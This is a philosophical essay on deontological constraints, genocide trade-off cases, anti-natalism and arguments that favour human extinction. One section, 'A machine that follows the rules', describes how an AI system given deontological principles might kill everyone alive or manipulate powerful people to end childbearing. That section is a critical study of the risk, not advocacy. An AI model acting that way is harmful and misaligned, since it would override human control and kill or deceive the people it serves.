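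The rule to minimize everyone's promise-breaking at this moment is relative to the time but not to the person. Few people, if any, would accept such a rule for genocide. It would require someone to commit one genocide to prevent five others at the same moment, but forbid it if the five were a year away.

The two rules about one's own conduct give different answers if the five coming genocides are hers. Suppose that years ago she built automatic weapons and aimed them at five peoples. She now regrets it, but can disable them only by destroying a sixth people. She should do it if her aim is to commit as few genocides as possible over her life, but not if the rule concerns only what she does now. According to *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?*, which credits the point to Kamm, constraints do forbid harming one innocent person to reduce the number one harms oneself. If so, a constraint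 is relative to both the person and the time, and its purpose can't be to minimize the wrongs she commits over her life.

Hammerton concludes that constraints must be rules to minimise something, and that consequentialism may then explain them best. "Never break a promise" can't guide Sylvia when she is unable to keep all three of her promises, because she violates it whatever she does. It doesn't even imply that breaking one promise is better than breaking all three. A deontologist could add a second rule, that she should break as few as possible when she can't avoid breaking some. Hammerton replies that this rule would already cover every case on its own, making the original rule redundant.

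The original rule still seems to matter, because César has a complaint. Hammerton thinks that any fault lies in the past, such as when Sylvia carelessly promised too much. But in his own example an unforeseen complication stops her from keeping all three promises, so she may not have been careless. She would still owe César an apology, which makes more sense if she has broken a rule than if she has followed the right one. This is clearer in the case of genocide. Someone who could only choose between destroying one people and destroying two should destroy one, but it would be grotesque to say that she had done that people no wrong.

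### A status that belongs to everyone

Kamm bases constraints on the victims instead of the agent. This seems to weaken the case for constraints, since there are more victims among the five peoples than in the sixth. Kamm answers, as Woollard (2008) explains in *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability*, that people have a status that depends on what others are permitted to do to them, not on what actually happens to them. She calls this status inviolability. The five governments kill 50 million people, but they don't lower anyone's status, because the killings remain impermissible. If morality permitted someone to destroy the sixth people to save the five, it would lower the status of all 60 million. Even the people saved would be permissible to kill if that would save enough others. Kamm wrote in 1992 that this loss of status follows from "the permission, not any actual violation of persons".

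Woollard thinks this argument proves that someone who cares about victims need not minimise their number. If what matters is people's status as beings whom nobody may kill in this way, an exception for preventing more killings would remove that status. But Woollard thinks the argument doesn't prove that people have this status.

She makes the point with a rival principle she calls Save. Leaving aside any sacrifice the rescuer must make, nobody may kill people or let them die unless at least as many would be killed or left to die under every alternative. Under Save, people are less inviolable but have more of what Woollard calls saveability, because others may not abandon them to avoid killing a smaller number. Save requires destroying the sixth people. A defender of Save can use Kamm's own reasoning to argue that everyone has a lower status if morality allows 50 million people to die for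 the sake of 10 million.

Kamm replies that saveability isn't a status of individuals, because it depends on how many others are in the same group. But her own constraint also depends on numbers. Kamm says that someone who has to kill either one person or five must kill the one. So Woollard seems right that the idea of status doesn't favor either principle. *Discerning subordination and inviolability* similarly objects that Kamm comes close to giving people the status of "being protected from consequentialism", which is what a critic wanted her to justify.

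The status can also come with a much higher risk of being killed. A woman who knew only that she belonged to one of the six peoples would have a 5 in 6 chance of being killed if everyone respected the constraint, and a 1 in 6 chance if the killing went ahead. Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher who defends a view like Kamm's, admits that the status has to be valuable enough to outweigh some increase in the risk of harm, but it is much less clear whether it could outweigh a fivefold increase.

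Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, argues that there are two puzzles. The first is how it can be rational not to minimise the harm one objects to. A deontologist can solve it by naming something that minimising harm wouldn't promote, such as clean hands or inviolability. But then she faces the second puzzle of how anyone could care more about that thing than about the people who will die. Bruns thinks earlier defences neglected this question. He defends a view close to Kamm's, on which people's moral standing takes priority over what happens to them. Kamm does better on the second puzzle than someone who cares only about clean hands, because she can at least say that the 50 million have this standing too, though that would be little comfort to them.

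### Chappell's six killings

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks that constraints fail by a standard deontologists themselves accept, which is that killing is extremely serious. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), five people are each about to murder a different victim, and a man called Protagonist may be able to stop them by killing a sixth person. Chappell compares four outcomes:

- **Five Killings**: Protagonist does nothing, and the five victims die.
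- **One Killing to Prevent Five**: he kills the sixth person, and the five live.
- **Failed Prevention**: he kills the sixth person to save the five, but they die anyway.
- **Six Killings**: he kills the sixth person for fun, and the five die too.

The argument starts from the claim that if an act is wrong, both the person who could do it and bystanders should prefer that it not be done. Since deontologists think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, they must prefer Five Killings over One Killing to Prevent Five. Chappell grants them this for the sake of argument, although it sounds odd.

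He then compares One Killing to Prevent Five with Failed Prevention. The second contains everything objectionable about the first, plus five more murders, so it must be vastly worse, by which Chappell means worse by more than one ordinary murder. Failed Prevention can't be worse than Six Killings, because the same people die and Protagonist at least meant well in Failed Prevention. Finally, Six Killings is worse than Five Killings by exactly one murder.

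These claims can't all be true. Suppose Five Killings scores −5 and Six Killings scores −6. One Killing to Prevent Five must score below −5, and Failed Prevention can't score below −6, so Failed Prevention is less than one point worse, even though it involves five more murders. The scores are only an illustration, since the argument does not assume that the badness of murders adds up. In the case of the six peoples, no deontologist should accept that, once she had destroyed one of them, it would matter less than a single genocide whether the other 50 million people lived or died.

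One response is that Failed Prevention is worse than Six Killings. *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020), an early version of the argument, attributes to deontologists the view that killing as a means is a special kind of killing. For this response to succeed, killing as a means would have to be more than five times as bad as an ordinary murder. Someone who kills in a desperate attempt to save five lives would then do something far worse than someone who kills for fun, which is very hard to believe.

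Another defence of constraints is that successfully preventing the other deaths matters less than it seems. Kieran Setiya holds that when five people will die unless someone wrongly kills another person, the damage "has been done" already, and killing that person only makes things worse. Chappell objects that the five are still alive, and that on Setiya's view little would be gained by saving them. Chappell is right to find that unacceptable, because a person tied to a railway track hasn't yet suffered the harm that matters most to him.

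The best premise to deny is the one about preference. A commenter on Chappell's essay distinguished how bad a situation is from how much immoral behaviour it contains. On that view Protagonist must not kill, but One Killing to Prevent Five is still the better outcome, and a bystander may prefer it. The rest of the argument then no longer counts against the constraint. Chappell answers that this gives up most of what made constraints important, and asks why Protagonist should care that killing would be "wrong" if everyone rightly hopes he will do it. *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) also rejects a compromise on which Protagonist should prefer not to kill but bystanders should hope that he does.

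Someone who thinks that constraints set no goal has less reason to worry. Her claim is only about what people should do, not what they should hope for. If she learned that Protagonist had killed one person and five others were alive, she could be glad about the five and still think that he should have refused. But she must accept that she and the utilitarian would often hope for the same news.

### What a bystander should do

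In *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, Segev considers someone who is about to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people, or to cut up a healthy patient for his organs. A bystander could offer the would-be killer a drink that would make him fall asleep and forget his plan. Segev thinks most people would say that she should offer it if the killing would be wrong. The legal theorist Larry Alexander, whom Segev cites, holds that bystanders have a reason to dissuade such a person and to threaten him with punishment.

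The usual explanations of constraints don't support this answer. They forbid people to do harm, intend it or use others as means, and a bystander who keeps the drink to herself does none of these. Deontologists also generally favour the better outcome when nobody has to break a constraint to bring it about. If the bystander would lose nothing by letting the killer save five people, it would apparently be wrong for her to stop him. Consequentialists avoid this conflict because, on their view, anything that makes an act wrong is also a reason for other people to prevent it.

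Suppose the bystander meets the woman who is about to destroy the sixth people. Segev distinguishes two positions that a deontologist could take. The first is that nobody has a reason to prevent other people's violations as such, so the bystander has no reason of that kind to offer the drink. The second is that everyone has such a reason, but it is weaker than the reason not to commit a violation oneself. This doesn't obviously support offering the drink either, because the drink would prevent one genocide and let five others happen. To conclude that the bystander should intervene, a deontologist would have to say that this one genocide matters more than the other five, even to someone who isn't committing it. Chappell's argument depends on that same preference.

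It seems more consistent to say that the woman must not destroy the sixth people but that the bystander need not stop her. This is awkward for the law. Segev points out that if there is no reason to prevent such acts, a state might punish people who commit them because they deserve it, but it couldn't justify the punishment as a way to deter such acts. He sets aside indirect reasons, such as the risk that leniency would encourage ordinary killers. Those reasons would matter a great deal outside the example, and so would any doubt about whether the five governments were going to act.

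## How principles against harm can favour extinction

The goal of minimising genocides gives a reason to favour human extinction, and other principles that seem to protect people have the same weakness. An empty world contains no suffering and no harm done by people. Few people who hold these principles want extinction, but several philosophers have shown that treating such a principle as an axiom can lead to an argument for it.

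### Smart's ruler

Negative utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, and that happiness counts for nothing. It grew out of a suggestion by the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper, who thought governments should try to reduce suffering and leave people to find happiness for themselves. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that the view has a terrible implication for a ruler whose weapon can kill every human being instantly and painlessly:

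- An act is right only if no other available act would leave less suffering.
- If the ruler spares humanity, people will suffer. If he uses the weapon, nobody will.
- Therefore he must use it.

The argument applies no matter how good people's lives are. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) describes a paradise where the only suffering left is mild and brief. If the ruler of this paradise could prevent the last headache by killing everyone, the principle would require him to do so.

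Most critics reject the premise that only suffering counts, and many of them prefer ordinary utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from happiness. Knutsson replies that their theory has a similar problem. In one case, 10 billion people live in a paradise without suffering, and each life scores 90. The ruler can kill them painlessly and replace them with 10 billion new beings, perhaps genetically improved or artificial, whose lives will score 91. Ordinary utilitarianism requires him to do it because the total rises by 10 billion, while negative utilitarianism doesn't require it because nobody suffers either way.

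Knutsson finds the replacement harder to accept than the destruction. He thinks killing to prevent something bad is generally less objectionable than killing to create something good, and mentions putting down an injured animal and shooting a man who is about to murder someone. These examples don't fit Smart's ruler well, because the animal benefits from its death and the man has made himself a threat, whereas most of the ruler's victims want to live and threaten nobody. But Knutsson only needs to show that Smart's case is no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism, and the replacement case seems to show that.

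Knutsson also defends the disputed premise directly. When he examines his own experience, including what people usually consider life's high points, he finds relief but nothing he would call better than neutral. Readers who remember enjoying something, such as a swim, may disagree, and Knutsson admits that he has little more to say to them. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to keep the spirit of negative utilitarianism without the duty to end all sentient life, by basing the theory on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

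Both kinds of utilitarian can say that a real attempt to kill everyone would probably go wrong. Wild animals would go on suffering without us, for example, and creatures like us might evolve again. Knutsson thinks such replies help the two theories about equally. The replies also don't answer Smart's case, because he assumes that the ruler's weapon works.

Someone who rejects both verdicts can deny that improving the total is enough to justify killing. Deontologists do this by arguing that harming people is much harder to justify than failing to benefit them. That principle protects people from the ruler, but some philosophers think it also forbids having children.

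### Benatar and the unborn

The best-known argument against having children comes from Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), which compares existing with never existing:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present, which is bad | absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | present, which is good | absent, which is not bad |

Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but that the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Never existing is therefore better in avoiding pain and no worse in lacking pleasure, so even a blissful life with a single pinprick is worse than never existing. He argues separately that real lives are much worse than that and that most people overrate their own. He concludes that having children is wrong and that it would be better if humanity died out. D'Alessandro (2024),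 in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, quotes him as adding that, other things being equal, it would be better for this to happen "sooner rather than later".

Benatar does not want anyone to hasten extinction by killing, which would cut short lives that people want to continue. His argument compares living with never existing, whereas someone who already exists has an interest in staying alive, which death would defeat. He therefore distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing, much as a film can be too bad to be worth going to see but not bad enough to walk out of. Even extinction through childlessness would be hard on the last generation, who would have nobody younger to grow their food or nurse them. Benatar considers whether people might be justified in having a few more children so that the population could shrink gradually.

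Many critics think an absent pleasure can be bad even when nobody misses it. They then face McMahan's dilemma about how strong a reason people have to create happy children, and perhaps they should also regret that happy Martians never existed.

Other critics accept everything in the table but deny that it makes existence worse. If pleasure is good and its absence merely neutral, a person who exists has an advantage that could easily make up for a pinprick. Benatar answers by comparing two men, one who often falls ill but recovers quickly and one who never falls ill. A quick recovery is good for the first man, but the second is no worse off without it. The comparison seems weak, because a quick recovery is good only as a remedy, whereas someone can enjoy music without having been in pain first. Still, a critic who counts pleasure as an advantage of existing also faces McMahan's dilemma.

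D'Alessandro gives another argument against having children, which needs neither Benatar's table nor his low opinion of human life. It relies on the deontologists' principle about harming and benefiting:

- Having a child causes someone to feel both pain and pleasure. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
- A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
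- The pleasures one can expect in a life are not dramatically greater than its pains.
- Therefore it is wrong to have a child.

If "dramatically greater" means five times as great, it is wrong to start a life with three times as much pleasure as pain, even if the person would be glad to live it.

The second premise is the easiest to question, since deontologists usually apply it when one person is harmed for another's benefit. A critic could say that a smaller benefit is enough when the person harmed also receives the benefit. A case described by the American philosopher Seana Shiffrin in 1999 challenges this reply. A rich man who wants to share his wealth drops gold bars from a plane, and one breaks a stranger's arm. The stranger keeps the gold and is better off overall, but he never agreed to the injury and seems to have been wronged. Anyone who thinks parents may impose pain on someone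 for the sake of a larger benefit must explain why the rich man may not do the same. One possible answer is that the gold bar interrupted a life the stranger already had, while the child had no other life to lose.

### Why doing nothing might seem required

People other than parents also affect who is born. A woman who drives to the supermarket for milk briefly delays other drivers, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, so a delay of a few milliseconds can change which one fertilises the egg, and therefore who is born. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, estimate that an act which slightly alters 700,000 days of people's lives has probably changed a conception. The new person will drive, have children and alter other people's days in turn. Over the centuries, buying the milk may lead to thousands of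 deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and prevent about as many.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare driving to the supermarket to rolling a pair of enchanted dice many times. Each low roll saves a stranger's life, each high roll kills a stranger, and the roller gets a dollar. Deontologists should refuse to roll, because the chance of saving someone doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone. The same reasoning seems to apply to the drive, where the reward is milk instead of a dollar.

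If the woman stays at home, other people will die whom her trip would have saved, but she will only have allowed those deaths. Suppose that, whichever she chooses, 100 people will die and 100 will be saved in ways nobody can foresee. Let each death count 3 against her if she causes it and 1 if she allows it, and let each rescue count 1 in her favour either way. Driving then scores 100 − 300 = −200, and staying at home scores 100 − 100 = 0. The milk is worth far less than 200. These weights are invented, but driving comes out worse whenever causing a death counts for more than allowing one and the extra credit for causing a rescue is too small to offset this.

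MacAskill and Mogensen defend the assumption about rescues with another case. Someone has a vial of medicine and can either save one person with it or let somebody else use it to save five. She should let the other person have it, so it doesn't seem to matter much who saves people.

The same reasoning applies to almost anything the woman might do, so she ought to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen mention *sallekhana*, the ideal death in Jain ethics, in which a person sits motionless until she starves and so harms no living thing. They present this conclusion as an absurdity that deontologists have to avoid. If everyone acted on it, humanity would die out within weeks, although nobody would have killed anyone.

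One could avoid this conclusion by saying that unforeseeable effects don't matter morally. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that every effect has some probability, and that there is no single cut-off below which people may ignore it. Even if a person may press a button that has a tiny chance of killing someone, it doesn't follow that she may press one that has the same chance of killing a million people.

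Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, makes a narrower exception, which D'Alessandro considers the correct response. On this view, doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the act, judged beforehand, doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm. The trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any particular person as to kill them, so the woman may go.

This exception also has a drawback, which a case of Kamm's illustrates. A town can buy an ambulance that automatically refuses to brake for a pedestrian if more patients on board would die as a result of stopping. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance lowers everybody's risk of dying. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong to buy it, but Unruh's exception seems to allow the purchase. Many deontologists would dislike that result, though it is much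 easier to accept than a duty to sit still and starve.

Deontologists could also end the paralysis by dropping the two asymmetries, between doing and allowing harm and between harming and benefiting. But then a rescuer would be permitted to drive over one person on a narrow path to reach five who are drowning. MacAskill and Mogensen prefer the reply that some acts aim to improve the very distant future, so their expected benefits could be large enough to justify the harms. A deontologist who accepts this reply can act again, but she also has to accept a highly demanding duty to help future people, and most deontologists want a morality that leaves them time for their own lives.

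### The cautious longtermist

Longtermists think the most urgent task is to give humanity a long and good future, so most of them want to reduce the risk of extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that those who dislike risk should perhaps try to hasten extinction instead.

He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless one. His model has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life for one person.

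| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

In Pettigrew's calculations, either charity would change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities would adjust in proportion. The Happy Future Fund would then raise expected value by about a billion units, and the Quiet End Foundation would lower it by about the same amount.

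Pettigrew doubts that people must maximise expected value, even if they agree about what is good. A birdwatcher can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, at 50, but it seems reasonable to choose the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice by letting cautious people give more weight to the worst outcomes and less to the best. Pettigrew represents their caution with a function R that changes the probabilities. A moderately cautious person might have R(p) = p^1.5, and would then value seeing 35 species for certain about as much as an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

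The weight of the best future is R of its probability, and the weight of the worst is 1 minus R of the probability of anything better:

- Long and happy: 0.00001^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million.
- Long and miserable: 1 − 0.9999999^1.5, or about 15 in 100 million.

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the miserable one now has almost five times the weight, and it is as bad as the happy one is good. Making both less likely is therefore an improvement, and the mediocre future is worth too little to change this. The Quiet End Foundation ranks first, doing nothing ranks second and the Happy Future Fund ranks last.

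Pettigrew extends the argument to donors who enjoy risk. In one example, the leader of eight roped-together climbers must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope and can't consult the others. She knows that five of the group would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that people who make dangerous decisions for others should give extra weight to the cautious. A donor who affects the whole future decides for everyone, and most people are cautious about risk.

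Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think the climbing case appeals instead to a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This duty doesn't require the leader to adopt anyone's attitude to risk. They also doubt that a Quiet End Foundation could succeed, because too many people want children. Hastening extinction would probably mean promoting war, engineered disease or dangerous technology, and any of these might leave survivors in the long miserable future that the donor most wants to avoid. It would be better to work against that future directly, for example by making permanent totalitarianism less likely.

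This is a good reason not to look for such a charity, but Pettigrew can stipulate that his is peaceful and effective. A longtermist who still wants to support the Happy Future Fund could insist that moral choices, at least, should maximise expected value. But then someone like the birdwatcher would be acting wrongly if she played it safe with other people's happiness. Or the longtermist could say that art and science make the happy future more valuable than its pleasures alone would. With R(p) = p^1.5, this reverses the ranking of the two charities if art and science make that future more than about two and a half times as valuable. But someone only slightly more cautious, with an exponent of 1.6, would still prefer the Quiet End Foundation even if they made it eight times as valuable.

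Keeping Buchak's theory has a drawback too. In another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's cases, civilisations on Earth and on a nearby planet will all become utopias, with a probability of 70 per cent, or all become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. Humanity can end itself now, or wait to find out whether it will be able to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well, which has a probability of 50 per cent. With R(p) = p^2, ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. On this theory, a cautious person should therefore choose extinction before finding out whether she could prevent the same gamble on the other planet, even though she thinks that gamble isn't worth taking. Pettigrew doesn't say which premise to reject, and remains agnostic about the conclusion.

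### A machine that follows the rules

D'Alessandro thinks that designers could make a powerful AI system dangerous by giving it some plausible versions of deontological principles. Many people expect such principles to make a system safe, because they forbid harm.

Suppose the system accepts the argument that it is wrong to create people, and expects humans to use the system to settle other planets or build digital minds. D'Alessandro thinks that if it only had to avoid doing wrong now, it presumably wouldn't kill people to stop them from having children. But some philosophers hold that a person should do a smaller wrong now to keep herself from doing greater wrongs later. A system that followed this rule might kill the 10^10 people alive today to avoid helping to create 10^23 others.

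A stricter rule against killing wouldn't remove the danger, because the system could look for permissible ways to end humanity. It might persuade a few powerful people that nobody should have children and leave them to convince or coerce the rest. If its principles were contractualist, it might reason, as Finneron-Burns does, that voluntary extinction wrongs nobody.

Other deontologists deny that numbers matter in the usual way, and some of them would toss a weighted coin to choose between saving a few people and saving many. A system that used this method to choose between human extinction and the death of half of humanity would have a one in three chance of choosing extinction.

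D'Alessandro suspects that most people who found that their moral theory recommended extinction would take this as strong evidence against the theory, but he worries that a machine might not. He doesn't claim that deontologists favour extinction, that research on moral AI is pointless, or that moral rules can never produce safe behaviour. His argument assumes that designers can give a system whichever principles they like.

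Critics can reject the rule about preventing one's own later wrongs. Kamm holds that nobody may harm one innocent person to reduce the number she herself will harm, and this view would forbid the system to kill the 10^10 people. The critics would then have to accept that the system must sometimes let itself do something far worse later. The system could also still try persuasion.

They could instead weaken the principle that makes having children wrong. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, people could have children whose lives would probably contain at least twice as much pleasure as pain. But that weighting would also permit killing one person to save three, which most deontologists think is wrong. D'Alessandro observes that the closer harms and benefits come to counting equally, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

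Adding an absolute ban on causing extinction would leave the system unable to act if the ban covered every risk, because almost any act has some tiny probability of leading to disaster. A ban that applied only above a certain probability would need a cut-off, and D'Alessandro thinks any cut-off would be arbitrary.

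## Destroying one people to save everyone else

Smart's ruler and the surgeon in Transplant both kill people who would otherwise have lived, whereas the person in the trade would kill only people who would die in the disaster anyway. In the table below, we assume that she is certain of the facts and that the killing would happen at the same moment as the disaster and be no more painful.

| Her choice | The people of 10 million | The other 8.29 billion |
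|---|---|---|
| Accept | die, because she kills them | live |
| Refuse | die in the disaster | die in the disaster |

The 10 million die in both rows, so her choice affects only whether the other 8.29 billion live.

Doctors once faced a choice with the same structure, when a woman in labour would die unless her doctor crushed the head of her unborn child, and the child couldn't survive in any case. Jonathan Bennett's *Whatever the Consequences* (1966), an attack on absolutism, quotes a writer on medical ethics who called this a question of "one murder against two deaths". In those terms, the choice here is between 10 million murders and 8.3 billion deaths.

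### Three claims that can't all be true

Because the victims die either way, these three claims conflict:

- The ban: destroying a people is always wrong.
- The no-losers principle: an option that is worse for nobody and better for some people is not wrong.
- The description: in the trade, destroying the people is worse for nobody and better for 8.29 billion others.

If the description is accurate and the no-losers principle is true, destroying the people is not wrong, so the ban is false. Any two of these three claims can be true together, so giving up one is enough to remove the contradiction.

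An absolutist can't dismiss the no-losers principle as disguised consequentialism, because it never requires anyone to lose so that others can gain. It also fits a common reason for having constraints. In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk (2022) recalls Nozick's point that a person who suffers for the good of others gets nothing that makes up for his loss. The trade seems to involve no such loss.

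Consequentialists give up the ban, and so do threshold deontologists, who think constraints can be overridden when enough is at stake. Contractualists probably do too. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, notes that on Scanlon's theory people may reject a principle only for personal reasons. Each of the 8.29 billion has a strong personal reason to reject a principle that forbids the killing, since she would die under it. It is hard to see what any of the 10 million would lose under a principle that allows it. This argument doesn't add up lives, so it would apply equally if the killing saved only one outsider.

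The no-losers principle therefore permits more than it seems to. Suppose a smaller disaster will kill only the 10 million and one foreign visitor, and that destroying the people would save the visitor. The principle implies that this is not wrong, and that it would not be wrong to destroy a doomed people to cure a bystander's headache. Many readers who would destroy one people to save everyone else would refuse to do it to cure a headache, which suggests that they accept the first act because it saves 8.29 billion lives, not because nobody loses.

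Some deontologists make a narrower exception to the ban. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the view that someone who hastens a death that is about to happen anyway doesn't cause it in the morally relevant sense. In its example, a rescuer may cut the rope to a man who is falling to his death and dragging the rescuer with him. Killing the 10 million may be similar. But cutting the rope seems acceptable partly because the falling man's weight is the danger, and the 10 million threaten nobody.

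Absolutists keep the ban, so they have to reject either the description or the no-losers principle.

### Whether being singled out is worse for the victims

The description is false if dying at someone's hands is worse for the 10 million than dying in the disaster. Kowalczyk cites Nagel, Scheffler and Parfit for the view that a deliberate killing is no worse for the victim than an accidental death. Thomson disagreed, and thought it worse for a person if strangers grab him off the street and take his organs than if he dies of organ failure after a long illness. But her example also includes terror and surprise, which the trade need not involve.

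Being killed as a means may be somewhat worse for a person, but Kowalczyk doubts that it is so bad that nothing could offset it. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* suggests that the killing could be less painful than the death it replaces. In the trade, suppose the disaster will burn everyone over several hours, while the killing would put the 10 million to sleep. Most people would prefer the killing for themselves. Some of the 10 million might resent that a human being had chosen them out of all the world's peoples, but others might be glad that their deaths saved someone.

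An absolutist could say instead that she would wrong the 10 million without making them worse off. A man who secretly watches his neighbour in the bath, for example, wrongs her even if she never finds out and her life is unaffected. If the neighbour is no worse off, this is a counterexample to the no-losers principle.

A defender of the principle can answer that losing one's privacy is itself a harm. Kowalczyk similarly argues that doctors who give a Jehovah's Witness a life-saving blood transfusion against his beliefs may harm him by taking away his autonomy. But the more wrongs the defender counts as harms, the harder it is to maintain that killing 10 million people against their will harms none of them. The defender's best case is therefore the one with the painful disaster, because the victims in that case gain something that might make up for their loss of autonomy.

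### The case for refusing

Kant comes close to saying that survival isn't worth an injustice. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he considers a proposal to spare a condemned criminal who agrees to undergo dangerous medical experiments. He thinks a court should reject the offer with contempt, however much doctors might learn. He also rejects the saying that it is better for one man to die than for a whole people to perish, because he thinks human life on earth has no value once justice is gone.

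Kant was writing about punishment, however, and objecting to courts that sell justice. Two years earlier, in *Perpetual Peace*, he had paraphrased "do justice though the world perish" as meaning that justice should reign even if all the *rogues* in the world perish. He added that the world would not end because it had fewer wicked people. The 8.29 billion aren't rogues, so this passage doesn't apply to the trade. His remark about the value of living on earth would apply, but it is hard to believe. People could still raise children and treat one another justly after a terrible injustice, which would be impossible after extinction.

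Anscombe's best-known defence of absolutism concerns President Harry Truman's decision to order the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Mr. Truman's Degree* (Anscombe, 1956) explains why she opposed Oxford's plan to give him an honorary degree. She writes that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. In her view, someone who bombs a munitions factory as carefully as he can, knowing that some civilians will die, need not be a murderer, but Truman was one because he killed civilians in two cities to make their government surrender.

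She then imagines a critic asking how she would choose between "boiling one baby" and letting a frightful disaster befall a thousand people, or a million. She doesn't answer directly. She grants that, given the conditions, the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives, and asks where the conditions came from. The Allies had insisted on unconditional surrender, although by her account they knew Japan wanted to negotiate. She concludes, "Every fool can be as much of a knave as suits him."

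This is a strong criticism of Truman, but it doesn't apply to the trade, where nobody's policy brought about the disaster. Anscombe would have to rely there on her principle about murder, which clearly forbids the trade, since the 10 million are harming nobody and their deaths are the means of saving everyone else. According to *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, her archive shows she was working towards a systematic theory of murder.

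In *War and Massacre*, written during the Vietnam War, Nagel (1972) tries to explain why a rule like hers might hold. He argues that hostile treatment of a person has to respond to something about that person, and suggests that the attacker should be able to justify it to the victim. Someone who abandons a man on a sinking ship can tell him, "You understand, I have to leave you to save the others." Nobody could say to the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender. That would be a justification to the world at large, and it would treat the victims as material for a bureaucratic operation.

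The trade does better than Hiroshima on Nagel's test, but doesn't clearly pass it. She could tell the 10 million that they will die today whatever she does, and that everyone else will live if she kills them. Truman could not have said this to the people of Hiroshima. Her justification includes a fact about the victims, that they have nothing to lose, but that fact doesn't make them an appropriate target.

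Nagel also answers the charge that absolutists care more about keeping their hands clean than about other people's lives. Murder can dirty a person's hands only if it is already wrong, so the wish for clean hands can't be what makes it wrong. If a killing were justified, the person who did it would keep her integrity. This rebuts the charge, but it doesn't show that absolutists are right to refuse to kill.

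Some absolutists have recommended accepting great losses in practice. During the Cold War, the West threatened to answer a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons that would kill millions of civilians. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987) conclude that this policy was unjustifiable. They write, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, that common morality required the West to oppose the Soviets but also ruled out any intent to kill innocent people.

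Grisez, in *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, had already argued that no bad consequence of dismantling the deterrent, including anything the Soviet Union might do, could justify keeping it. He objected to the intent to kill rather than to the weapons, and he rejected the excuse that the deterrent was a lesser evil. Hanink notes in *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* that the three authors still regarded undeterred Soviet power as a real menace. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* treats their book as a "conservative" defence of unilateral nuclear disarmament.

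Even so, their answer sacrifices much less than refusing the trade would. A disarmed West might have lost its freedom, but most of its people would probably have lived, and disarming might even have made human extinction less likely. Their example shows that absolutists can follow the rule when it means a great loss, though that loss did not include everyone's death.

### Bennett's doctor

Bennett thinks that anyone who accepts the rule "never kill an innocent human, whatever the consequences" either hasn't seen what it involves or is obeying an authority without question. In his main example, a doctor can save a woman only by an operation that kills her unborn child. If he doesn't operate, the woman dies, and he can then deliver the child alive. Absolutists forbid the operation in every such case because it would kill the child, while not operating would only let the woman die.

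Bennett accepts this description and asks what it means. The doctor can be equally sure of either death and wants neither, so two differences remain. One is that the child's death follows more immediately from what he does with his hands, which Bennett considers morally irrelevant. The other is how many other ways of moving would also have led to the death. If Joe kills a calf, relatively few of the other ways he could have moved would have led to its death, whereas if he lets it die, almost all of them would have.

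Bennett can't see why the number of ways to bring about an outcome should matter. We would not think better of a murderer on learning that he could have killed his victim in five ways rather than one. In the trade, almost anything the person could do except destroy the one people, from praying to playing cards, leads to 8.3 billion deaths. Bennett does not see the number of these alternatives as a reason to choose one of them.

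Anscombe replied in print with just two sentences, which Healy (2007) reproduces in *Blogging avant la lettre*. Anscombe takes Bennett's argument to depend on the idea that if something results from your not doing an act, it results from whatever you do instead, and she says this doesn't seem right on the face of it. It would indeed be odd to say that the woman died as a result of the doctor's writing up his notes. But Bennett already denies that the doctor kills her by sitting at his desk, so Anscombe needed to say more.

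A better reply uses Bennett's concession that it can matter morally whether a person acts for the sake of a death. Bennett says the doctor doesn't, because he crushes the child's head only to remove its body. But the person in the trade acts for the sake of deaths, since destroying the people is the means of saving everyone else. An absolutist could therefore accept everything Bennett says about the doctor and still refuse the trade. This gives the absolutist only a reason against the killing, however. The absolutist also needs to show why no number of lives could outweigh that reason, and neither Anscombe nor Nagel fully explains this.

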